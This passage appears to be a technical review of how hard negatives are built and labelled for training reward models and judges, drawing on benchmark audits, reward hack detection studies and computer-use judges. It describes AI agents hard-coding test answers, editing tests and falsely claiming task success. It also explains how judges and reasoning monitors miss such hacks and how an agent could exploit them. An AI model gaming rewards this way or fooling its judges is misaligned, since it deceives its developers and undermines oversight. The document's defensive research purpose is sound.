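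Existing reward models did not do well on these pairs, where guessing would be right half the time. The best language model judge, Qwen-Plus, was right 70.0 percent of the time, though it had also generated some of the trajectories, which may have affected its result. The best conventional reward model, which gives each trajectory a single score, reached 69.2 percent. On the hardest planning conversations, GPT-5 scored 45.8 percent, which is consistent with guessing on only 73 pairs. Newer models may do better.

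Some of the judges' mistakes would be easy for an agent to exploit. Judges often preferred agents that made unnecessary tool calls over agents that answered directly. They also gave credit for retrying a failed call, even when the agent repeated the call unchanged. The paper reports scores by task type, not by source of negative, so it is unclear whether the edited trajectories were harder to judge than the natural ones.

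Performance on Plan-RewardBench corresponded to how well judges chose among an agent's attempts at other tasks. Wang, Hu and colleagues had an agent attempt each task four times on a separate tool-use benchmark, then asked different judges to pick the best attempt. Always taking the first attempt gave a score of 48.7, and a perfect judge would have reached 61.5. With Qwen-Plus as the judge, the score was 55.1. The weakest judge on Plan-RewardBench reached 49.4, about the same as picking at random.

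### Do edited errors resemble real ones?

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) edited formal mathematics on a larger scale in *FormalRx*. They started with 17,825 Lean statements that faithfully translate a problem or theorem from English. They also listed 28 kinds of translation error, such as a wrong quantifier, a missing condition on a variable, or a division that discards the remainder because Lean is working with whole numbers.

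For each statement, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote an altered version for every kind of error that could apply. This produced about 70,000 altered statements, and the researchers kept the 56,673 that compiled. Claude Sonnet 4 then classified the errors again to check the labels, which left 52,521 statements. Each of these compiles and has a label identifying the error and its location. In a manual check of 200, 98 percent had the right label.

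The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to recognize and correct the errors. On altered statements held out from training, it had an F1 score of 0.881 for telling wrong translations from faithful ones. F1 combines the share of wrong translations that the model catches with the share of flagged translations that are wrong. On ConsistencyCheck, a set of real errors that experts found in two existing collections, it scored only 0.596.

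It would be easy to conclude from this that edited errors are poor substitutes for real ones, but the two test sets also differ in their mix. About three quarters of the statements in the first set are wrong, compared with about a third in ConsistencyCheck. A model that called every statement wrong would score 0.86 on the first and 0.50 on the second. A fairer comparison looks at wrong and faithful translations separately, before and after training:

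| Test set | Model | Wrong translations caught | Faithful translations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered statements | Before training | 87% | 34% |
| Altered statements | After training | 84% | 82% |
| Real errors | Before training | 64% | 68% |
| Real errors | After training | 65% | 73% |

The last column follows from the paper's reported accuracy, precision and recall. Training made a large difference on the altered statements, where the model stopped rejecting most of the faithful translations. The difference was small on one set of real errors and almost zero on a second set, whose labels have known faults.

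One possible explanation is that the model learned to recognize Claude Sonnet 4's writing. Claude had rewritten every wrong statement in the training data and none of the faithful ones, so any habit in its Lean code would mark a statement as wrong. The model may also have become familiar with the collections the faithful statements came from. Either way, a developer who trains on edited negatives should test on natural ones. Having Claude also rewrite the correct examples, without changing their meaning, would stop its style from distinguishing them from the wrong ones.

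### Training a model to produce negatives

Instead of editing outputs one by one, a developer can train a model to generate wrong ones. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* does this for mathematics with GRPO, but reverses the usual aim of getting the right answer. The reward for each response is:

| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right format, wrong answer | 1 + λ₁m + λ₂c |
| Right format, correct answer | λ₂c |
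| Wrong format | −1 |

Here m is the score from a reward model trained to prefer correct solutions, and c is a language model's rating of the reasoning. Both run from 0 to 1. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each counts. The reward is highest for a wrong response that both models score highly.

The format check is needed because the generator could hack this reward too, for example by leaving out its final answer so that the grading program finds nothing to mark as correct. To pass, a response must meet five fixed rules, and a language model must confirm that the response contains real mathematical working. The researchers also rounded the reward model's score to one of 11 levels, which gives the generator less to gain from small changes that fool the reward model.

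The format check and the requirement that answers be wrong, both part of the generator's reward, mattered in an experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model. The model averaged 33.3 on five mathematics benchmarks before training, and 34.5 after DPO training with the generator's responses as the rejected examples. The average after training fell below the starting score when either term was removed, to 31.5 without the format check and 27.0 without the wrong-answer requirement. The larger drop was probably because many of the rejected examples were then correct.

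In the main experiment, the researchers started with models that they had already trained by reinforcement learning. They then ran DPO with each model's own correct responses as the preferred examples. The rejected examples were either ordinary wrong answers or responses from the generator. The average scores over seven benchmarks were:

| Model | Reinforcement learning alone | With ordinary wrong answers | With generated negatives |
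|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.1 | 44.4 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.7 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.0 | 27.4 | 28.3 |

These averages are higher than the paper's, which divide the sum of the seven scores by eight. The ranking is the same either way. The generated negatives did better than ordinary wrong answers for all three models, but improved on reinforcement learning alone by only 0.3 to 0.6 points. The paper's abstract claims a 2.03-point improvement over models trained by reinforcement learning. That figure matches the gap to another baseline, in which the researchers fine-tuned the model on wrong reasoning.

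The gains were also uneven. The larger Qwen model's score rose from 85.7 to 90.4 on ARC, a set of school science questions, but fell from 39.9 to 36.4 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

The generator's mistakes also differed from those in ordinary wrong answers. Ordinary wrong answers mostly contained errors of logic, whereas the generated ones mostly relied on a false fact or a misremembered theorem within otherwise coherent reasoning. These errors may be harder to spot, but a model trained only on them would see fewer of the logical errors that models make naturally. The evidence that the generated answers look plausible is somewhat circular, because it comes from the same reward model that the generator was trained to score well on.

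### Learning from better and worse failures

Jung and colleagues also trained a model to produce negatives, but they never rewarded it for failing. Their failure agent and the main agent start as copies of the same model, and training repeats these steps:

1. Both agents attempt the tasks, and the researchers collect every attempt that scores below 1.
2. They pair failures at the same task and train the failure agent with DPO to prefer the one with the higher score.
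3. They train the main agent to prefer expert solutions over failures by either agent, and better failures over worse ones.

The failure agent learns only from unsuccessful attempts, but step 2 keeps pushing it towards success. After training, it still completed between 40 and 50 percent of the tasks. It produced more hard negatives than the earlier method Jung and colleagues compared it with. Hard negatives rose from 22.7 to 25.0 percent of attempts in the shopping environment, from 5.4 to 14.1 percent in the science environment and from 3.2 to 7.5 percent for database queries. In the shopping environment, they rose only because the failure agent failed more often, and their share of failures fell from 47 to 41 percent.

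With Llama-2-7B, the main agent outscored the earlier method in every environment, by 3.7 points on shopping, 4.4 on database queries, 4.1 on familiar science tasks and 6.5 on unfamiliar ones. These gains average 4.7 points. The paper's printed average score of 64.1 would mean a gain of 5.8 points, but the four scores average 63.1.

A control experiment suggests that the negatives, rather than simply the use of a second model, caused the improvement. When Jung and colleagues replaced the failure agent with a second agent trained to succeed, the main agent scored 62.8 on the shopping tasks instead of 66.7.

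This method needs a reward that gives partial credit. With a pass-or-fail reward, every failure scores zero, so no failure ranks above another. Partial credit can also be misleading. In the leap-year task, the honest near-miss and the hard-coded exploit both pass two of the four hidden tests, so the failure agent's reward would not favor either one.

### Which method suits which purpose?

None of these studies compares all the methods on the same tasks, so any comparison has to draw on separate experiments:

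| Method | What it mostly finds | How realistic it is | Possible giveaway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting ordinary attempts | Near-misses | Very, if the attempts come from the model in training | Differences in length or style between good and bad attempts |
| Telling agents to cheat | Exploits | Real actions, but prompted | The instruction and the agent's comments on it |
| Editing correct outputs | Near-misses of a chosen type | Uncertain, and weak in the Lean experiment | The editor's style, or text that does not match the actions |
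| Training a generator | Near-misses | Depends on the reward used to train it | A preference for one kind of mistake |

In these studies, only the second method specifically targets exploits, but the others could be adapted to do so. For example, a developer could edit a correct program into one that hard-codes its answers. Baldo and colleagues did something similar in a different setting, where they wrote counselling replies to show habits that their reward model favoured. This approach only works for exploits the developer already knows about, whereas an agent told to cheat can find new ones.

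The main cost of sorting and editing is often judging the results. Wang, Hu and colleagues give a formula for the number of calls to a judge:

calls ≈ S × N × J + S × P × J′

S is the number of tasks, N the number of candidates per task and J the number of judges who score each candidate. P is the number of pairs per task, and J′ is the number of judges who check each pair. With 1,000 tasks, 10 candidates per task, three judges per candidate, four pairs per task and one final check per pair, the total is 34,000 calls. If simple form checks first removed candidates at the rate Kolekar and colleagues found, the total would fall to about 15,000. For coding tasks, hidden tests could replace most of the remaining calls.

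Telling agents to cheat takes more compute per task, because most tasks yield no hard negatives. *Terminal Wrench* needed over 40,000 trials to find 395 candidate tasks. Training a generator takes a lot of compute at first, but each new negative then takes little. The generator may need retraining as the main model improves, because negatives that used to be hard for the model become easy.

The final check in Plan-RewardBench can remove the negatives that developers most need against reward hacking. If a judge has to agree that the negative is worse, the check removes wrongly labelled pairs, but also every exploit that fools the judge. Confirming those exploits takes evidence that the judge didn't have, such as new hidden tests, a search of the code for copied answers or a review by a person.

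### A selection procedure

The procedure below combines these methods for a task that has both a form check and a semantic acceptance test. It audits rejected outputs and accepted ones, because successful exploits will be among the accepted ones. Exposure is how often the model in training produces an exploit, multiplied by how often the judge wrongly accepts it.

```
for each task:
    candidates = attempts by the model in training
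               + attempts by agents told to cheat
               + edited copies of correct outputs

    for each output in candidates:
        if it fails the form check:
            discard it
        else if it passes semantic acceptance:
            if an audit finds an exploit:
                add it to negatives as "exploit"
            else:
                add it to positives
        else if separate evidence confirms the failure:
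            add it to negatives as "exploit" or "near-miss"
        else:
            send it to a person

    for each negative:
        pair it with a positive for the same task,
            matching the source model, prompt and length if possible
        remove any instruction to cheat, and comments about it

keep the pairs that the current reward model finds difficult
choose near-misses and exploits separately,
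    giving more weight to exploits with high exposure
```

In the leap-year task, this procedure discards the function with the missing bracket and keeps `year % 4 == 0` as a near-miss. It can catch the hard-coded function even if that function passes the hidden tests, as long as the audit compares the constants in the code with those in the visible tests.

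## How often are the labels wrong, and what does an error cost?

A negative example is useful only if the output really failed. If an acceptance test rejects a correct output, the model learns to avoid good work, and if the test accepts a wrong one, the model learns to repeat a mistake or an exploit. Audits of coding benchmarks, Lean translations and reward hack detectors have found many errors of both kinds. Selecting for difficult negatives tends to pick out the wrongly rejected outputs.

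### Tests that reject correct code

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that developers long used to compare coding models. Each task starts from a reported problem that an open-source Python project's developers later fixed. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and writes its own fix. Hidden tests then determine whether the model's fix passes. Some check that the problem is gone, and others check that the rest of the program still works.

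OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these tasks, which OpenAI chose because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every flaw they reported. They found serious flaws in 82 tasks, or 59.4 percent:

| Flaw | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
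|---|---|---|
| Tests require implementation details that the task does not specify | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests check features that the task does not mention | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other | 7 | 5.1% |

One task is to fix Pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code, so that it no longer ignores type annotations. The developers' own fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import it by that name. The name isn't in the task description, so a model can fix the tool correctly and still fail with an import error before any test in the file runs. In another task, the developers fixed three faults in a mathematical function, but the description covers only one. Models often fixed that fault correctly, then failed the tests for the other two. These rejected solutions would look like excellent hard negatives, even though they did what the task description asked.

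The audit counts flawed tasks, not wrongly rejected outputs. A model can also fail a flawed task because its code is wrong, and OpenAI does not say how many of the rejected solutions were correct. The 59.4 percent applies only to the 138 audited tasks. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4 percent of the full benchmark of 500, and if the reviewers were right, that is a minimum, because the other 362 tasks were not audited. The share was probably so high among the audited tasks because models keep failing tasks with unfair tests. A developer who looks for tasks that a model nearly solves but keeps failing will also find tasks with unfair tests.

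These flaws remained despite human review. When OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks to filter out unfair tests and vague descriptions.

OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark with longer tasks, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks by running tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process identified 200 tasks as broken (27.4 percent of the public tasks). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their review identified 249 as broken (34.1 percent). OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken.

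Some of the broken tasks have the opposite fault: their tests check so little that an incomplete fix passes. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4 percent of the benchmark, compared with 4.1 percent in the agents' review. Weak tests may be harder to notice than unfair ones, since people have no reason to investigate when a solution passes.

The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, then at least 10 percent of the benchmark consists of broken tasks that the best model passed. Weak tests could explain some of these passes. In other cases, the model may have guessed the required details from the surrounding code or known the original fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the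 benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

### Selecting difficult negatives concentrates the errors

An invented example shows how a small error rate can become a large one. Suppose a model produces 600 well-formed outputs, 240 correct and 360 wrong. The acceptance test rejects 10 percent of the correct outputs and 95 percent of the wrong ones. The developer then keeps only the rejected outputs that the current reward model is worst at distinguishing from accepted ones. This step keeps 80 percent of the rejected correct outputs, because they look correct, and 10 percent of the rejected wrong ones.

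| Stage | Correct outputs | Wrong outputs | Mislabelled share of negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| All well-formed outputs | 240 | 360 | |
| Rejected by the test | 24 | 342 | 6.6% |
| Kept as the hardest | about 19 | about 34 | 36% |

In general, if the test rejects C correct outputs and W wrong ones, and the selection step keeps a fraction k_C of the first and k_W of the second, then

mislabelled share = k_C·C / (k_C·C + k_W·W)

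Selection increases this share whenever k_C is larger than k_W. In the example, k_C is eight times k_W, so the ratio of correct to wrong outputs among the negatives rises eightfold, from about 1 to 14 to more than 1 to 2.

The percentages are invented, but there is good reason to expect k_C to be larger. A wrongly rejected output is correct, so an accurate reward model should score it about as highly as the accepted output in the same pair, which makes the pair hard by definition. Improving the reward model could even increase the mislabelled share, because more of the real failures would become easy while the mislabelled pairs stayed hard.

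A developer who keeps every negative still has part of the problem. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the size of the training update from each pair is proportional to 1 minus the probability the reward model already gives to the labelled preference. Suppose that probability is 50 percent for the hard pairs in the example and 99 percent for the easy ones, with one pair per negative. The mislabelled pairs are then 6.6 percent of the data but contribute about 32 percent of the total size of the updates.

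The share of negatives that are mislabelled also grows as the policy improves, as with the rejected Lean translations from stronger models. If 540 of the 600 outputs were correct, nearly half of the negatives would be mislabelled before selection and 88 percent after it. With real tests, the starting share can also be higher than 6.6 percent. In *Beyond Compilation*, human reviewers considered 19 percent of the rejected translations faithful.

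One remedy is to check the labels after selecting for difficulty, when there are fewer to check. In the original example, the developer would review about 53 outputs instead of 366. If this second check cleared 90 percent of the wrongly rejected outputs and mistakenly cleared 5 percent of the real failures, the mislabelled share would fall from 36 percent to about 6 percent.

A second check works only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Another test that imports `get_annotation` would reject the same correct solutions. The engineers who audited SWE-bench Pro instead compared the task description with the tests and the developers' fix, which let them conclude that the tests were at fault.

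### What a wrong label teaches

The harm from rejecting a correct output depends on the other attempts at the same task. Suppose GRPO samples eight rollouts for the Pyreverse task and all eight fix the tool correctly, but none names a function `get_annotation`. Every reward is then 0, so every advantage is also 0. The developer wastes some computing time, but the policy learns nothing wrong.

Now suppose one of the eight uses that name and passes. The mean reward is 0.125, so this rollout gets an advantage of +0.875 and each of the others gets −0.125. Training reinforces the name, although the other seven solutions were just as good. A preference pair made from the same rollouts would contain two correct solutions and teach the model to prefer the one with the right name.

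A model may produce such a name because the original fix was in its training data. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI staff considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter in Django, a framework for building websites, though the description did not explicitly ask for it. The model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added the parameter around version 4.1. Rewarding this solution above others would favour memory of the project's history over the ability to fix the fault.

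Unfair tests can also encourage reward hacking. If every honest solution fails, an agent that edits the test file or hard-codes the expected result may be the only one in its group to earn the reward, which would give it the same +0.875 advantage. If the developer turned the group into preference pairs, the exploit would be the preferred output and a correct solution could be the rejected one.

Accepting wrong outputs causes problems even when the tests are fair. In the invented example, the test accepts 18 of the 360 wrong outputs, and these make up 7.7 percent of the 234 positives. If their mistakes are unrelated, training won't strongly favour any one of them. But if all 18 use the same exploit, they all push the policy towards it, and it becomes more common in the next round of rollouts.

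One way to compare such patterns is by exposure, the share of all rollouts in which the pattern appears and the judge wrongly accepts it. Suppose an honest mistake appears in 10 percent of rollouts and the judge accepts it 5 percent of the time, while an exploit appears in 2 percent of rollouts and the judge accepts it half the time. The mistake's exposure is 0.5 percent and the exploit's is 1 percent, so the exploit deserves more attention even though it appears one-fifth as often.

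### A proof does not confirm a translation

In formal mathematics, a completed proof might seem to settle whether a translation is good. Lu, Wang and Liu (2026), in *FormalEvolve*, tested a system that searches for many Lean translations of each problem and keeps those that compile and satisfy a judge model. A separate prover model then gets 64 attempts per problem to prove the accepted translations. The researchers also compared translations from their system and simpler methods with the original problems by hand:

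| Translations reviewed | Faithful | Partly faithful | Seriously wrong | Not fully faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the judge, ProofNet | 128 | 12 | 10 | 15% |
| Accepted and proved, ProofNet | 93 | 13 | 26 | 30% |
| Accepted and proved, CombiBench | 18 | 4 | 7 | 38% |

ProofNet contains undergraduate mathematics, and CombiBench contains combinatorics problems. On ProofNet, errors were twice as common among the proved translations as in the sample that had only satisfied the judge. The two samples cover different problems and partly different methods, so the proof requirement may not explain the whole difference. But a wrong translation is often easier to prove than a faithful one, especially if it is vacuous. Keeping only proved translations could therefore raise the share of wrongly accepted outputs among the positives, much as selecting for difficulty raises the share of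 wrongly rejected outputs among the negatives.

A failed proof attempt is also weak evidence that a translation is wrong. One ProofNet problem asks for a proof that no group of order pq is simple when p and q are prime. Lu and colleagues show a translation from their system that states exactly this. The judge accepted it, but the prover never completed a proof of it. The prover did complete proofs of the translations that two simpler methods produced for the same problem.

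The prover also failed on most of ProofNet's own 186 reference translations, proving a stated theorem for only 34 of them in 64 attempts each. A developer who treated unproved translations as negatives would have rejected the other 152.

### Exploits that judges miss

Developers often use language models to look for exploits that tests miss. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) used TRACE, a set of 517 coding trajectories, to measure how well this works. At least one reward hack appears in 268 of the trajectories, and the other 249 contain none. In one hack, an agent that was supposed to make a program faster changed its time limit instead.

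Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the trajectories from a list of 54 kinds of hack. For the innocent ones, the researchers asked for conversations that don't contain a particular hack, but where a reader has to think carefully to see that. Three software engineers reviewed the results and accepted about 81 percent. The trajectories average 26 messages. Because they are invented, their hacks may differ from those that agents discover in training.

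The researchers tested judges on single trajectories and on groups of five or ten, similar to the groups of rollouts in GRPO. The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45 percent on single trajectories and 63 percent when it could compare several. Comparison may help because an ordinary solution shows the judge what honest work looks like.

The paper describes the higher score as the share of hacks detected, but defines it as a macro F1 score, the average of the F1 scores for hacks and for innocent trajectories. On a set as balanced as TRACE, random guessing would score about 50 percent. A judge that never flagged an innocent trajectory could score 63 percent while catching only about 35 percent of the hacks, or 45 percent while catching about one in eight. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved this way on single trajectories, flagging no innocent ones but missing most of the hacks.

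Judges also had to classify the hacks they found. They mostly scored between 0.6 and 0.95 on hacks that changed the code or tests in a recognizable way, such as by editing a test or targeting particular test cases. They scored between 0 and 0.4 on hacks that required understanding the wider context, such as whether the agent was using leaked information or misusing a tool. Human reviewers did well on both kinds. The judges' scores cover only hacks they had already detected, so they do not establish that judges miss context-dependent hacks more often.

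Deshpande and colleagues read 34 trajectories for each judge to see why it made mistakes. Judges often excused a hack because the user in the conversation had accepted the result. They also trusted agents that admitted to a shortcut, and treated deliberately poor solutions as ordinary bad engineering. An agent could learn to exploit the first two errors by persuading the user or describing its shortcut frankly.

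Adding judges may not help much. The three best models gave the same verdict 90.9 percent of the time, so they would often miss the same hacks.

Judges identified hacks more accurately when 90 percent of the solutions in a group were free of hacks than when only 25 percent were. If a policy learned an exploit during training and began using it in most of its rollouts, comparing them would therefore become less reliable. A developer could add older, trusted solutions to each group for the judge to compare against.

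### "Hard negative" has another meaning for detectors

The judges in TRACE are general-purpose models, but developers can also train a model to detect bad behaviour. In *OwlSight*, Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to read another model's reasoning and decide whether it shows a behaviour that the user describes, such as deception or reward hacking. In this setting, a positive example shows the bad behaviour, so the hard negatives in the training data are trajectories that resemble the bad behaviour but don't show it. For example, an agent may notice or even discuss an exploit, then decide not to use it.

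Of the 1,444 training examples for reward hacking, 216 are hard negatives of this kind. The data also includes some failed exploits as positives, because the agent took concrete steps towards cheating.

Detecting reward hacking remained difficult for OwlSight and for newer general-purpose models. Yan and colleagues multiplied the share of guilty trajectories that a monitor caught by the share of innocent ones that it cleared, and reported the result out of 100. Random guessing would score 25. They tested each monitor with descriptions of a specific exploit and with a general description of reward hacking:

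| Monitor | Specific description | General description |
|---|---|---|
| OwlSight | 18.0 | 40.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11.4 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 40.6 | 2.8 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 43.9 | 0.0 |

None of the monitors did well with both. OwlSight's average over all 11 behaviours was much higher, at 69.6 for specific descriptions and 66.8 for general ones. Its weakness on reward hacking may come partly from using one decision threshold for every behaviour. It also reads only the task and the agent's reasoning, not the tool results or the final answer, which could have helped it identify an exploit.

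The two uses of the term can cause a serious mistake if a developer combines datasets. The leap-year task shows how the labels change:

| Trajectory | Label for training the agent | Label for training a detector |
|---|---|---|
| Notes that the tests are easy to game, then writes the full calendar rule | Positive | Hard negative |
| Hard-codes 2000 and 2024, and passes the visible tests | Hard negative | Positive |
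| Tries to hard-code the years, but fails the visible tests | Negative | Positive |
| Forgets the century rule | Hard negative | Negative |

If a developer used OwlSight's hard negatives as rejected examples for an agent, training would penalize the first trajectory. The agent would learn to avoid a correct solution, or to stop mentioning weaknesses in the tests. Merging the datasets would create the wrong labels, even if each set was correct for its original purpose.

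## What does a reward model learn from hard negatives?

A reward model can learn to reward the wrong features even when every label is right. A preference pair records which output is better but not why, and training strengthens the model's response to every difference between the two. A well-formed exploit differs from a correct program much less than an unparseable program does, so the model has fewer ways to rank the pair correctly without detecting correctness.

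### How much each pair counts

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the loss on a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right preference:

L = −log σ(m), where m = r⁺ − r⁻

The margin m is the preferred output's lead over the rejected one. The derivative of σ(m) is σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), so by the chain rule

dL/dm = −σ(m)(1 − σ(m)) / σ(m) = −(1 − σ(m))

For a model with parameters θ, the gradient of the loss is therefore −(1 − σ(m)) times the gradient of the margin, an expression that Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, also derive. Training moves against the gradient, so each pair pushes its own margin up with a weight of 1 − σ(m):

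| Margin | Probability of the right preference | Weight of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 |

A pair of outputs that the model scores equally counts about 28 times as much in training as a pair whose scores differ by 4 in the right direction, and a pair that the model ranks the wrong way round counts even more. Preference pairs cannot teach the model what score should count as success, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the differences between them unchanged.

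### A reward model with two features

The smallest useful example is a reward model that adds up two features:

r = w_f × form + w_c × correctness

Form is 1 if the output parses, correctness is 1 if it does the task, and each is 0 otherwise. In the leap-year example, the function with the missing bracket has the features (0, 0), the hard-coded function has (1, 0), and the correct function has (1, 1).

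Suppose a developer trains this model on pairs of correct and unparseable outputs, with both weights starting at zero. The margin is w_f + w_c, so the weights grow at the same rate, and both are 2 when the margin reaches 4. Each pair then contributes only 0.018 to the gradient for each weight, so training has almost stopped. The hard-coded function never appeared in the data, but it scores 2, halfway between an unparseable output (0) and a correct one (4).

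A score of 2 is enough to reinforce the exploit. Suppose GRPO samples four functions from a weak policy. If three are unparseable and score 0, and one is hard-coded and scores 2, the mean reward is 0.5 and the hard-coded function gets an advantage of +1.5.

Now suppose the developer adds pairs of correct functions and exploits. Both outputs parse, so form cancels and the margin is simply w_c. These pairs start with a margin of 2 and move only the correctness weight. If training continues until their margin is 4, the scores become:

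| Output | After the easy pairs | After adding the exploit pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Unparseable | 0 | 0 |
| Exploit | 2 | 2 |
| Correct | 4 | 6 |

The exploit's score has not changed, but in a group with one correct function, one exploit and two unparseable functions, its advantage falls from +0.5 to 0 because the correct function now raises the mean. In the group with no correct function, the exploit's advantage is still +1.5. Pairing exploits only with correct outputs therefore does little to discourage the exploit when the policy cannot yet solve the task. The developer would also have to pair exploits with honest failures, but this model has no feature that separates them, since a near-miss such as `year % 4 == 0` has the same feature values as the exploit.

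### When every exploit carries a mark

Manufactured negatives often share a trait besides being wrong, such as a style of comment or a typical length. A third feature in the model represents this trait, and it is 1 on every manufactured exploit and 0 on every correct output. The developer trains a new model from zero on pairs of correct outputs and exploits marked with this feature.

The margin is now w_c − w_m, where w_m is the weight on the mark. Raising the first weight and lowering the second help equally, so the model splits its effort between them. At a margin of 4, w_c is 2 and w_m is −2:

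| Output | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct, unmarked | 2 |
| Exploit, unmarked | 0 |
| Correct, marked | 0 |
| Exploit, marked | −2 |

The model rejects an unmarked exploit with a margin of 2 instead of 4. It also gives an unmarked exploit the same score as a correct output that has the mark. A test on new pairs from the same process would show neither problem, because every exploit in them would have the mark.

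A more conspicuous mark reduces the margin against unmarked exploits further. If its value were 2 instead of 1, the same training would leave a margin of only 0.8. In a real model, the style of a comment may well be easier to detect than the correctness of a program, so an even split between them is probably optimistic. Putting the mark on both outputs in each pair removes the problem, because the mark then cancels, as form did.

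### False successes in computer use

Agents that operate a computer often finish by reporting that the task is complete, whether or not it is. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested how well judges detect false reports of success. They collected 1,019 trajectories from web, Android, Ubuntu and Windows tasks, of which 440 succeeded and 579 failed. Three people labelled each trajectory, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. Twenty-seven vision-language models, which read images as well as text, then judged the trajectories from the agent's written thoughts and actions and the last five screenshots.

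Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one. The judges relied heavily on the text. Removing the agent's thoughts and actions lowered their accuracy by 7.2 points on average, while a different choice of screenshots changed it by less than half a point. Sun and colleagues conclude that a confident closing claim can fool a judge that relies on the agent's own account. That is plausible, but removing only the thoughts lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. Much of the useful text was therefore the list of actions, which is reasonable evidence for a judge to use.

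The researchers also assembled a hard set of 284 trajectories, most of which the human annotators had disagreed about. About 70 percent are failures, and many of those read like completed tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, the most accurate judge in the study, scored 69.7 percent on this set, no better than a judge that rejects everything.

Sun and colleagues trained OS-Shepherd, a cheaper judge, from the open model Qwen3.5 in two stages. In the first, the model learned to imitate the reasoning and verdicts of stronger judges on 96,600 examples. The researchers kept a trajectory only when several of those judges agreed on it almost unanimously. This supervised stage made the model much more accurate, mainly by making it less lenient.

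The second stage used GRPO on about 3,100 trajectories, most of them false successes that the model still misjudged. The researchers looked for errors that the model could recover from, meaning that its most likely verdict was wrong but some of its sampled verdicts were right. A correct verdict earned 1, a wrong one in the right format 0.1, and a badly formatted one 0. The results for the 9-billion-parameter version, before any training and after both stages, were:

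| Test set | Model | Failures caught | Successes accepted | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Before | 59.9% | 98.9% | 79.4% |
| Full | After | 86.0% | 86.6% | 86.3% |
| Hard | Before | 14.1% | 97.7% | 55.9% |
| Hard | After | 57.6% | 66.3% | 61.9% |

On the hard set, the share of failures caught rose by 43.5 points, but the average of the two columns rose by only 6. Most of the change came from the judge becoming stricter rather than better at telling successes from failures. Sun and colleagues similarly report that the second stage, which caused the larger shift on the hard set, reduced wrong acceptances but increased wrong rejections, leaving the model's overall ability to discriminate about the same.

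Training on preference pairs could not have produced a stricter threshold, because that amounts to subtracting a constant from every score, which leaves the ranking within each pair unchanged. OS-Shepherd could learn a stricter threshold because training rewarded each of its verdicts separately.

A stricter judge can still be worth having. Suppose a developer samples many attempts and keeps one that the judge accepts. If a share p of the attempts is correct, and the judge wrongly accepts a share α of the failures and wrongly rejects a share β of the successes, then the chance that the chosen attempt is correct approaches

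p(1 − β) / (p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α)

Agrawal and colleagues prove this for a judge that never rejects a correct attempt. They argue that wrong acceptances put a ceiling on performance, whereas wrong rejections only slow the search. The second claim holds when α is 0, but when the judge makes both kinds of error, wrong rejections also lower the ceiling.

Training OS-Shepherd raised this ceiling from 33 to 40 percent, given the hard set's mix of successes and failures. It would have risen to 50 percent if the judge had caught the same failures without rejecting more successes. Even after training, most of the hard trajectories the judge accepts are failures.

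OS-Shepherd was also strict on three older benchmarks that supplied none of its training data. On two of them, where most attempts succeed, it caught far more failures than general Qwen judges, including one about 44 times its size. But Sun and colleagues did not compare the second training stage with an equal amount of training on ordinary trajectories, so it is unclear how much choosing false successes helped.

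### The same negatives with a different loss

In *CWM*, Banerjee (2026) keeps the negatives the same and changes how the model learns from them. The model must recognise which actions are possible in ScienceWorld, the simulated science environment that Jung and colleagues also used. Each training example contains one valid action and 16 invalid ones. Some of the invalid actions produce no change, some trigger an error message, and some would be valid in a different task.

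Banerjee trained two scorers from Qwen2.5-7B. The baseline learned to classify each action separately as valid or invalid. The contrastive scorer learned mainly from a loss called InfoNCE, which compares the valid action's score f⁺ with all the invalid scores fᵢ⁻ at once:

L = −log [ exp(f⁺/τ) / (exp(f⁺/τ) + Σ exp(fᵢ⁻/τ)) ]

The temperature τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the hardest negatives. With one negative and τ = 1, the loss is the Bradley–Terry loss. With several negatives, training pushes each one's score down in proportion to exp(fᵢ⁻/τ). Banerjee set τ to 0.6, so training pushes a negative down about 148 times as hard as one that scores 3 points lower. A second, smaller term penalised the scorer when the valid action scored less than 2 points above the average negative.

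The test included a kind of negative that neither scorer had seen in training. It was a valid action with one word changed so that its physical effect was different, such as "cool the water" in place of "heat the water". The figures below are the share of cases in which each scorer ranked the valid action first:

| Negatives in the test | Cases | Separate classification | Contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|
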